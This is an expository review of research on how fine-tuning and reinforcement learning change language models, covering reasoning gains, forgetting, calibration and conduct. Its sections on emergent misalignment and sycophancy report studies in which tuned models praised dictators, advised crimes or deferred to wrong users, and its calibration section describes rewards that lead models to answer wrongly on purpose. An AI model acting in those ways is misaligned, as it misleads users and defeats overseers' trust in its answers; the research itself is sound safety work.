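Token replacement uses the trained model's own words. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce the gain while leaving word choice to the base model. They collected a reasoning model's activations for each sentence it wrote and used a small sparse network to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 categories of reasoning step. For each category, they trained a direction, a vector added to the base model's activations to make it more likely to produce the reasoning model's next token in that kind of sentence.

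The base model then wrote the answers. Wherever the two models disagreed on the next token, the program used the reasoning model's activations to choose a category of step and added the matching direction to the base model's activations. Another small trained network set the strength of this addition. The reasoning model thus determined when to take each kind of step, and the directions were meant to bring out steps the base model could already take.

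Across nine pairs of models and three sets of maths problems, the rebuilt models recovered about 76% of the gap between base and reasoning model for the four RL-trained models, but only 11% for the other five. Those five are QwQ-32B, which had both SFT and RL, and four purely distilled models, which average about 8%. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 for the fairest comparison, which is between reasoning models built on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B.

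| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Rebuilt model | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning behaviours it already has, while distillation adds new ones. Their control experiments support the claim about timing. In two RL pairs, choosing the category at random cut the recovered share from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. The harm done by a fixed "Wait" rule also supports this claim.

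It is less clear that the base model already had these behaviours. The directions were trained on the reasoning model's text, so they may add something the base model lacked. Morris and colleagues' thirteen-parameter adapters show that a very small trained addition can have a large effect. Also, most of the tokens that helped in the replacement experiment were ordinary wording, which is hard to classify as particular reasoning steps.

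The low figure for distillation is even harder to interpret. SFT changes a model's probabilities at many more positions than RL does, including stylistic ones, so a dozen directions may reproduce its effects poorly even if it teaches no new reasoning. R1-Distill-32B required steering at about 23% of tokens, compared with 12% for the RL model of the same size. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method of finding directions may work less well for distilled models. Yue and colleagues' results are better evidence that distillation teaches new ability, because it raised accuracy at every number of attempts they tried.

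### Formatting gains and reasoning gains

Some of the gain from RL comes from writing answers in the form that earns the reward. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by grading every answer both strictly and leniently. The strict grading, like the reward, required the right number inside specified answer markers. The main starting model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is already instruction-tuned.

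| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with the required markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After 600 steps of RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Before RL, with added activation features | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

Strict accuracy more than tripled, but the rise in lenient accuracy was small and could be due to chance. The last row comes from an experiment with no training. Du and colleagues identified the features in the model's activations that RL had strengthened most. These features were mainly active on paragraph breaks, arithmetic operators and the marks around formulas. Adding them to the starting model had about the same effect as the 600 steps of RL.

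Longer training also improved reasoning somewhat. After 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and 98% of answers had the required markers. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the test had about 120 problems, so the gain is about 13 more correct answers. Another experiment found features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, but adding them to a starting model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that RL had gained. The arithmetic seems to depend on computation that continues throughout the answer, which a constant addition to the activations can't supply.

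Du and colleagues tested whether RL had made new problems solvable for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They selected 29 GSM8K problems that the model got wrong when always taking its most probable token, but got right after RL. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts. It was already right in 23.5% of single attempts on these problems, so the result doesn't show what RL does for problems that the base model almost never solves.

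How much of RL's gain can be matched by prompting seems to depend on the difficulty of the problems. On GSM8K, a few solved examples in the prompt raised the base model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly the 76.0% that the RL model reached without examples. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised the base model's score from 36.0% to 45.2%, only about a third of the gain from RL, which raised it to 61.4%.

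### Effects on other tasks

Training on mathematics also changes how a model handles unrelated tasks. Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems twice, once with SFT on correct solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B and once with RL on the final answers. The table gives average scores over four tests of each kind. The other reasoning tests cover science, medicine, programming and planning. The remaining tests include following instructions and answering questions about a conversation.

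| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| After SFT on long solutions | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| After RL | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

Most of SFT's gain in other reasoning came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 68.6%. In programming, SFT lowered the score from 29.7% to 21.9%, while RL raised it to 40.6%.

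The collapse in the last column probably reflects changed habits more than lost knowledge, though it matters to users either way. On HaluEval, a test of recognising false statements, the SFT model scored 2.3%. Guessing on yes-or-no questions would score far higher, so most of its replies were probably in a form that the scoring program couldn't use. The style of its maths training can carry over to unrelated tasks. When asked for a resignation email, the SFT model wrote tokens such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively". The base model ranked 158 of the SFT model's tokens differently, compared with 14 of the RL model's.

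RL also preserves earlier abilities better than SFT when the two methods teach a new task equally well. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of training settings for each method. They compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. The RL models kept their earlier abilities almost unchanged, while the SFT models lost more of theirs as they improved at the new task. RL had this advantage even without a KL penalty in its objective.

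Their explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and RL tends to find one close to the starting model. They demonstrate this with a small network that has to tell even digits from odd ones, where any even label counts as correct for an even digit. Suppose that for a picture of a 4 the network gives probability 0.6 to "4", 0.1 to "8" and 0.3 to "9". RL can remove the wrong answer and leave the ratio of "4" to "8" at six to one. The new probabilities are 0.86 and 0.14, and their KL divergence from the old ones is log(1/0.7), or 0.36. If SFT instead uses data that labels every even digit "8", the network becomes just as accurate, but the divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.3.

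In this small experiment, divergence from the starting model on the new task predicted forgetting very well (R² = 0.96), whichever training method was used. Changes in the weights predicted it much less well (R² between 0.34 and 0.58). When Shenfeld and colleagues gave SFT the labels that required the least change, it caused even less forgetting than RL. They also tested which feature of RL reduces forgetting. Training a language model only on its own correct answers, without penalising wrong ones, preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. A method that penalised wrong answers but used text from other models behaved like SFT. The source of the text therefore mattered more than penalising wrong answers.

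The relationship is looser in language models, where R² was 0.71. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that RL forgets less than SFT, but a larger KL divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. The correlation between the two was only 0.52, which would account for about 27% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger divergence on one task damages performance on others, and they haven't tested the rule on frontier models.

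SFT does not have to cause severe forgetting either. Joshi and colleagues avoided most of it by considering old abilities when they chose training settings. Changing the training text can also help. In both *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing*, SFT on answers written by an RL-trained version of the model caused less forgetting than ordinary SFT. This method requires an RL run first, so it is most useful to developers who already have an RL-trained model and want to transfer its skill to another copy of the starting model.

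## Character and conduct

Fine-tuning can change what a model refuses, what opinions it gives and how it treats users, while barely changing its scores on knowledge tests. This is partly because the model already learns many kinds of conduct in pretraining. To predict web text well, it has to continue a doctor's blog, a conspiracy forum and a film villain's speech, each in its own manner. Fine-tuning can then change the model's usual conduct by making one of these manners more likely.

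### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this idea into a general account of AI assistants. A persona in this account is a character whose words the model can predict, such as a real person, a figure from a novel or a robot from a film. Pretraining teaches the model many personas. Post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and the model writes the Assistant's lines when it answers a user.

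On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. For two candidate characters A and B,

new odds of A against B = old odds × (probability that A would reply this way / probability that B would)

Suppose a model starts with a probability of 98% that the Assistant is an honest expert and 2% that it is a saboteur. An honest expert leaves a security hole in 1% of programs, and a saboteur leaves one in half. One training example with a security hole multiplies the odds of the saboteur by 50 and raises its probability to about 51%. A second example raises it to 98%. But if the user has asked for a flawed program to show to a class, both characters would write one, so the odds don't change.

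Korbak and colleagues also interpret KL-penalised training as Bayesian inference, but over answers instead of characters. Real training makes many small weight changes and doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly. Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't support a strict version of their own Bayesian account.

This view helps explain some odd results. *The Persona Selection Model* describes an experiment in which a model trained to use archaic bird names then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by putting the number of U.S. states at 38. The bird names and the state count have little in common except that the same kind of person would write both. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors", as a human author would.

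Studies of models' activations also show that much of the material for a character is in place before post-training. Marks and colleagues cite work that found a direction in instruction-tuned models' activations that tracks how strongly a model is acting as an assistant. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that a simple classifier could detect emotion from a base model's activations as well as from an instruction-tuned model's. These results don't show that post-training works by choosing among characters. That idea is easier to test by giving a model unusual training data.

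### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known test of this kind, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with a program that contained a security hole. When asked questions unrelated to code, the tuned models praised dictators, recommended crimes and expressed a wish to harm people. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that misaligned answers made up 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure better indicates how often a user would see such an answer, because nobody picked those 48 questions for their results.

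The study also included two controls. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes in its summary. The other control used nearly identical insecure code, but the user's request presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The code itself therefore can't be the whole cause. The request changed what the code implied about whoever wrote it, as in the calculation above.

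In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but the matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect doesn't depend on damage to that training.

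Reinforcement learning had the same effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers in one subject at a time, and it became misaligned on other subjects. A reward is a single number per answer and doesn't describe a malicious character, so the character had to come from the model itself. The tuned model sometimes referred in its written reasoning to playing a "bad boy persona".

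Results on open models vary more. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice and got misaligned answers in 17% to 35% of samples on the eight selected questions. Insecure code has a weaker effect on such models. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and got 3.4% misaligned answers with a LoRA adapter but 0.3% when they trained all the weights. Training all the weights doesn't always keep the rate this low, since the same model gave about 19% misaligned answers when all its weights were trained on bad medical advice.

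Nadaf could not reproduce the result of the educational control in the answers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Models trained on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, while those trained on the educational version gave 4.5% to 8.0%. Nadaf also cites Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), who report that emergent misalignment mostly does not appear in open models. Emergent misalignment occurs in several large models and with several kinds of bad advice, but its size depends heavily on the model, the data and the training method.

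### Conduct shifts while abilities hold

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, measured conduct and knowledge in the same models. They fine-tuned four models on the insecure code and, separately, on the secure code. GPT-4o then rated the alignment of the models' answers to the eight selected questions on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
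|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

None of the four models had a detectable loss of accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test. GPT-4o and Qwen3 scored about 2 points lower after training on insecure code, which could be due to chance, and Qwen3.5 scored higher. The test used only 228 questions, so it could have missed a small loss, but not one as large as the fall in alignment. A model can therefore score normally on a test of knowledge or skill after fine-tuning has badly damaged its conduct. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's earlier safety training even when the new data is harmless.

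The change is often easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. It then gave almost no misaligned answers. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, although the resulting model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The first fine-tune probably didn't destroy the model's ability to behave well, since so few examples on another subject could hardly have restored it.

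### Features for bad characters

Wang and colleagues also looked for the bad character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down activations into recognisable features like a crosscoder, but for one model at a time. It had learned 2.1 million features from pretraining text. The team picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after training on wrong answers, then added each one to the activations of the original GPT-4o to see whether the model would give misaligned answers.

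The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on pretraining passages that quote morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Several other strong features were active on sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

These features suggest why the effects of narrow training spread. Every example of bad advice becomes more probable if the model writes as a character who gives bad advice. Strengthening that character lowers the loss on the whole training set at once, while learning each wrong answer separately takes longer. But the model also picks up the character's habits in other areas. The constant push towards baking or cats in narrowly tuned models arises in a similar way. This mechanism also explains how a very small update can have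 such a wide effect.

Vetter and colleagues tested the account on their four open models. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice from the same field, which cancels out changes due to the field itself. In the misaligned models, features for manipulation, sarcasm and attempts to get past a model's restrictions were more active, while features for refusals and the assistant's identity were less active. The team then strengthened about 30 chosen features per model, one at a time, in models without the bad training, and about a fifth caused misalignment. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with 35% for the most misaligned fine-tuned version of that model. Features drawn at random from the 200 whose activity had risen most almost never caused misalignment.

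To find out where the features come from, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web pages through the models and collected the pages on which each harmful feature was most active. Many were about villains, domination or coercive control, and others had only a mocking tone in common. If the model had learned its bad characters from such pages, training on them again might elicit those characters. The table gives results for Gemma 3 27B, trained on 1,000 examples at the same learning rate.

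| Training examples | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| The collected pages, tidied up and paired with a matching request | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| New requests and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote from the collected pages | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| New requests and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote from random pages | 4.0% | not above 10% |

Fine-tuning on the human-written pages mostly made the model incoherent. When a language model rewrote the same content as an assistant's answers, it had a clear effect, more than twice as large as with random pages, so both content and form matter. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the model already has the character and that fine-tuning attaches it to the assistant's role, which requires examples in the assistant's voice. Their evidence about where the features come from is weaker than their evidence about what the features do, because the web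 pages came from an open collection that may differ from the models' own pretraining data, and a page that activates a feature may not have helped to create it.

### Blocking the character during training

If fine-tuning relies on a character that the model already has, making that character unavailable during training should prevent the misalignment. Nadaf tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model processed the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious, so the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Averaging these differences in four fields, including medicine and code, gave a small set of directions that the fields largely shared. Nadaf fixed these directions before doing any harmful fine-tuning.

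During fine-tuning on bad advice, Nadaf then removed from the activations h whatever lay along those directions:

h′ = h − SSᵀh

Here the columns of S are the directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. This step reduced the share of the tuned model's answers that were misaligned from 27.7% to zero (0 of 2,100). Removing the same number of random directions instead left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

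The most serious limit of this result is that the model also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data. Its score for giving such advice in the trained field fell from 0.90 to zero. Nadaf can't tell whether the intervention removed something specific to broad misalignment, removed the model's capacity to portray any bad character, or stopped the harmful fine-tuning from working. The random directions are also an imperfect comparison, because they may account for much less of the model's normal activity.

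The experiment covers a single model, trained with LoRA adapters. Its directions came from an instruction-tuned model, so they existed before the harmful fine-tune but may not date from pretraining. Drake and Eberstadt offer some evidence that such directions date from pretraining, though the effect is small. When they took a similar direction from one Qwen model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining, 2.8% of answers became misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction.

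Blocking also prevents misalignment better than it reverses it. When Nadaf removed the directions from an already misaligned model, misalignment fell by only about a third. A slightly different intervention can make misalignment worse. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed Qwen2.5-7B away from the direction during training on bad medical advice, instead of deleting the direction, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%.

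### What the persona model fails to predict

The persona selection model doesn't predict which character a training set will bring out. Incompetent programmers also write insecure code, so the insecure-code data could just as well have produced a careless but well-meaning model. Marks and colleagues list malice, subversion and sarcasm as the traits that such code suggests, but they already knew the result when they made the list.

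It also doesn't predict how consistent the new character will be. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They then showed each resulting model two descriptions of AI systems, one aligned and one misaligned, and asked which it resembled. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description in at least 96% of trials. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time. Yet for over 90% of test questions, the models trained on bad legal or security advice gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts. A single malicious character should have described itself the same way in all six cases, unless it was lying in three of them. A model's description of itself is therefore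 poor evidence of its conduct.

Costa and Vicente argue that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's general ability to portray characters. They had models answer a questionnaire about moral views while playing each of 100 characters. GPT-4o gave one of the two most extreme ratings in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Its answers for the same character also became less stable. A shift to a darker Assistant character wouldn't by itself explain why the model also played the other characters with less nuance. Much of the damage also appeared after harmless training, so emergent misalignment accounts for only part of it.

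Other behaviour doesn't fit any plausible character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the network simulating its character badly, as an actor might after receiving contradictory directions. That may be right, but it is hard to refute with examples of strange behaviour, because any of them could be attributed to poor simulation.

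Post-training also affects text outside the Assistant's lines. In one test, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they would toss a coin, then pose a harmless probability problem if it landed heads or ask for help with mass poisoning if it landed tails. The model then had to continue the user's message with the result of the toss. It gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. In tests of this kind, its base model typically gave each outcome a probability near 50%. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains. The persona account is most useful for predicting how training will generalise, but each prediction still needs to be checked.

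### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when they are wrong, is a milder and more common change of conduct. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how it arises in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly on its own and added a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. At least one such sentence changed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answer on about a third of the questions it had answered correctly.

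Each attention layer of a transformer consists of several heads, which copy different information from earlier tokens to the current one. To find the heads responsible for sycophancy, Chen and colleagues ran the model with and without the user's opinion in the prompt. They then replaced one head's output in the first run with its output from the second, and measured how far this restored the correct answer. In Llama, heads from about halfway up the network onward retrieve the answer, whether or not the user has given an opinion. A few earlier heads carry the user's opinion, and the later heads then retrieve the answer the user named. Replacing the outputs of four early heads reduced sycophantic answers from 100% of the selected cases to 13.5%.

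Most of these heads already exist in the base model. In Llama 3.1 8B, seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same before and after tuning. Tuning raised the early heads' average effect from 0.051 to 0.116 but barely changed that of the late heads, which went from 0.117 to 0.118. The tuned model retrieves answers as it did before, but the user's opinion has more influence on which answer it retrieves.

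The doubling probably overstates the general change, because it refers to the heads that were strongest in the tuned model. Across all the early heads, effects grew by about a third. The base model's version of the test also presented the wrong answer as a plain statement rather than a user's opinion. Following such a statement helps a model predict documents, since a text that has just given an answer will usually repeat it. Tuning seems to have strengthened this tendency in a setting where it does harm.

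Preference data can reward sycophancy. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Bharadwaj and colleagues found the same preference in language models used as judges. KL-penalised training can amplify a slight preference for agreement, just as it can amplify a slight preference for certain words. If raters chose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, training with a KL coefficient of β = 0.1 would push a model that agreed with 20% of mistaken users towards agreeing with about 65%.

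Chen and colleagues compared Llama only before and after its whole post-training, so their results can't show that the preference stage strengthened the early heads. Those heads also don't account for all sycophancy. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", without naming another answer, a largely different set of heads was involved, and several of them suppressed the model's original correct answer. An intervention that stops a model from adopting a user's stated opinion may therefore leave it just as likely to abandon a correct answer when the user expresses doubt.

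## Confidence and variety of answers

A model's confidence is useful if it shows which answers a user should check. Base models' probabilities often do this fairly well. Fine-tuning usually moves probability onto fewer answers, which can make a model overconfident and its answers less varied.

### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, testers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers. If a model gives 100 answers at 95% confidence and 80 of them are right, the gap for that bin is 0.15. The expected calibration error is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

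ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

If those 100 answers make up a tenth of the test, they add 0.015 to the error.

Low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is informative. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A tester can get the confidence from the model's token probabilities, ask the model for a percentage, or look for words such as "probably", and these methods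 can give different results.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but that they no longer did after reinforcement learning. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine later models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers working with open models.

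### Base and tuned models compared

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. They used the probability each model assigned to each letter, A to D, as its confidence in that option. They tested the tuned models with and without the chat template to separate the effect of the weights from that of the prompt. The table gives the expected calibration error.

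| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and calibration error by 13.1 points. The chat template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of error, so most of the increase in calibration error came from the change to the weights. The increase ranged from 2 points for the larger Llama model to 32 for the smaller Gemma model. Asking the models to state their confidence as a percentage did not help. For Qwen3 30B, this method gave an error of 0.40 before tuning and 0.68 after.

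Multiple-choice tests can't show what happens when a model makes up a name. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore put 22,267 short factual questions to five pairs of base and tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters in *The Alignment Paradox*. They defined confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens. The base models each gave 38 to 104 wrong answers with at least 95% confidence, while their tuned versions gave 560 to 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many.

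Part of this rise occurs because tuned models are more confident in general, including when they are right. For Qwen3-8B, right answers at this level of confidence rose from 1,885 to 5,140, and wrong ones from 50 to 1,768. The share of these confident answers that were wrong rose from about 3% to 26%. Someone who checks only the answers below 95% confidence would miss far more errors after tuning.

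Without the chat template, three tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base models. The exact multiples are unreliable, because the paper gives two different counts for Qwen3-8B with its template, 1,768 and 924. Sampling more answers to the same question often fails to expose these errors, because the tuned models repeated the same false answer in 68.4% of cases. A score based on how much sampled answers differ in meaning had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for tuned ones.

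The wording of an answer isn't a dependable warning of error either. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), answers with a hedge were wrong more often than answers without one (64.0% versus 40.2%), but 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. These figures don't include a comparison with base models, so they don't show whether fine-tuning caused the problem.

### Bias towards the model's own answers

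When a model rates its confidence in a normal chat, the chat template marks the answer it is rating as its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer either in the model's turn or in the user's message, then asked the tuned model how likely the answer was to be correct. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by 15.8 points when measured as the probability of the word "true", 18.1 points when the model gave a percentage, and 26.8 points when it chose a phrase between "very low" and "very high".

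The researchers did this for all four options of each MMLU question. Only one option can be right, so a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total was 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8 to 22 points.

This is the opposite of what sycophancy would produce, since a model that tends to agree with users would be expected to rate their answers more highly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model rates an answer in its own turn as if it had been confident enough to choose it. In this experiment, the model had not chosen the answer, because the researchers had put it there.

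A simple remedy for this bias is to copy the model's answer into a user message before asking how likely it is to be right. On MMLU this reduced calibration error by 10 to 26 points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. That range probably overstates the benefit, because three quarters of the options in this test are wrong, so anything that lowers confidence in all of them will reduce the error. But the remedy also reduced the error by 8 to 14 points on GSM8K, which has no list of wrong options. It requires an extra request for each answer and doesn't change the model's weights.

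### Why tuning makes models overconfident

Minimizing the SFT loss pushes a model towards certainty. Suppose experts would give one answer to a question 60% of the time and another 40%. If the training data contained the question hundreds of times, the model would reach the lowest loss by predicting those percentages. But SFT data usually contains a question only once, with one answer, so the model can keep lowering the loss by raising that answer's probability towards 100%.

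Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that supervised fine-tuning alone raised calibration error on MMLU for Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. Their remedy, label smoothing, lowers the training token's target probability, to about 0.9 with 10% smoothing, and spreads the rest across the vocabulary. Complete certainty then raises the loss instead of lowering it. Label smoothing reduced calibration error with almost no change in accuracy, but it helped an 8B Llama model much more than the 1B and 3B versions.

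Preference fine-tuning can worsen overconfidence through the reward model. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared identical answers that differed only in their stated confidence scores, and every reward model tested favoured the version with the higher score. A language model trained on such rewards learns to express high confidence whether or not its answers are right.

DPO has no reward model, but its loss never reaches zero, so widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers always lowers the loss a little more. Huang, Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO for ten passes over the data. Between the first pass and the eighth, confident errors rose from 1,630 to 2,409 and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. They also tried a version of DPO that caps the gap, with a smaller cap where the starting model is uncertain. The model trained this way made 1,559 confident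 errors after eight passes. After one pass, however, the cap reduced confident errors by only 2.4%, so it mainly protects against the effects of very long training.

Rewarding right answers has a similar effect. Suppose that on many questions a model assigns a 60% probability to one date and 40% to another, and that these probabilities match how often each date is right. If it samples its answers in those proportions and gets one point for each right answer, it averages 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 points per question. If it always gives the more likely date, it averages 0.6. Reinforcement learning that maximises points therefore pushes that date's probability towards 100%, which makes the model more accurate but less calibrated, because the date is still right only 60% of the time.

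Ordinary scoring also gives no credit for admitting ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score, so developers who optimise for these benchmarks favour models that guess. Training with verifiable rewards creates the same incentive when a refusal and a wrong answer both earn zero.

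One proposal is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and to score a correct answer as 1 point, a wrong answer as −t/(1 − t) points, and declining to answer as 0. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure should then decline, because its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point. A model that is 95% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points. For any t, the expected score from answering is positive exactly when the chance of being right is above t.

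This argument explains guessing better than it explains miscalibration. A model with no information about a person's birthday is perfectly calibrated if it gives each date a probability of 1/365, but it will be wrong almost every time it names a date. Kalai and colleagues prove a related result for pretraining. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contains no errors. The model can avoid these mistakes only by declining to answer, which the usual scoring discourages.

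A developer can also reward calibration directly, but *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that with some rewards, a model may learn to answer wrongly on purpose so that its confidence is accurate. Suppose a right answer earns half a point and the model loses the square of the difference between its confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On a question the model has a 30% chance of getting right, an honest attempt with 30% confidence earns 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.21 = −0.06 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, which is better. If a right answer earns a full point instead, the honest attempt averages 0.09 and scores better than the deliberately wrong answer.

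How well reinforcement learning calibrates a model also depends on the confidence levels the model states beforehand. Reasoning models often state nearly the same high confidence every time, so there are few other values to reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses SFT before reinforcement learning to teach the model a wider range of confidence levels, with targets based on the model's own repeated attempts. This improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

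### When base models are calibrated

Pretraining only teaches a base model to predict tokens, so it isn't obvious that the model should be calibrated at all. On open-ended questions, the same answer can also be worded in many ways. The probability of one answer is split between wordings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so neither string's probability is the model's confidence that the answer is Paris.

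*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. The largest group counts as the model's answer, and its share of the samples is the confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

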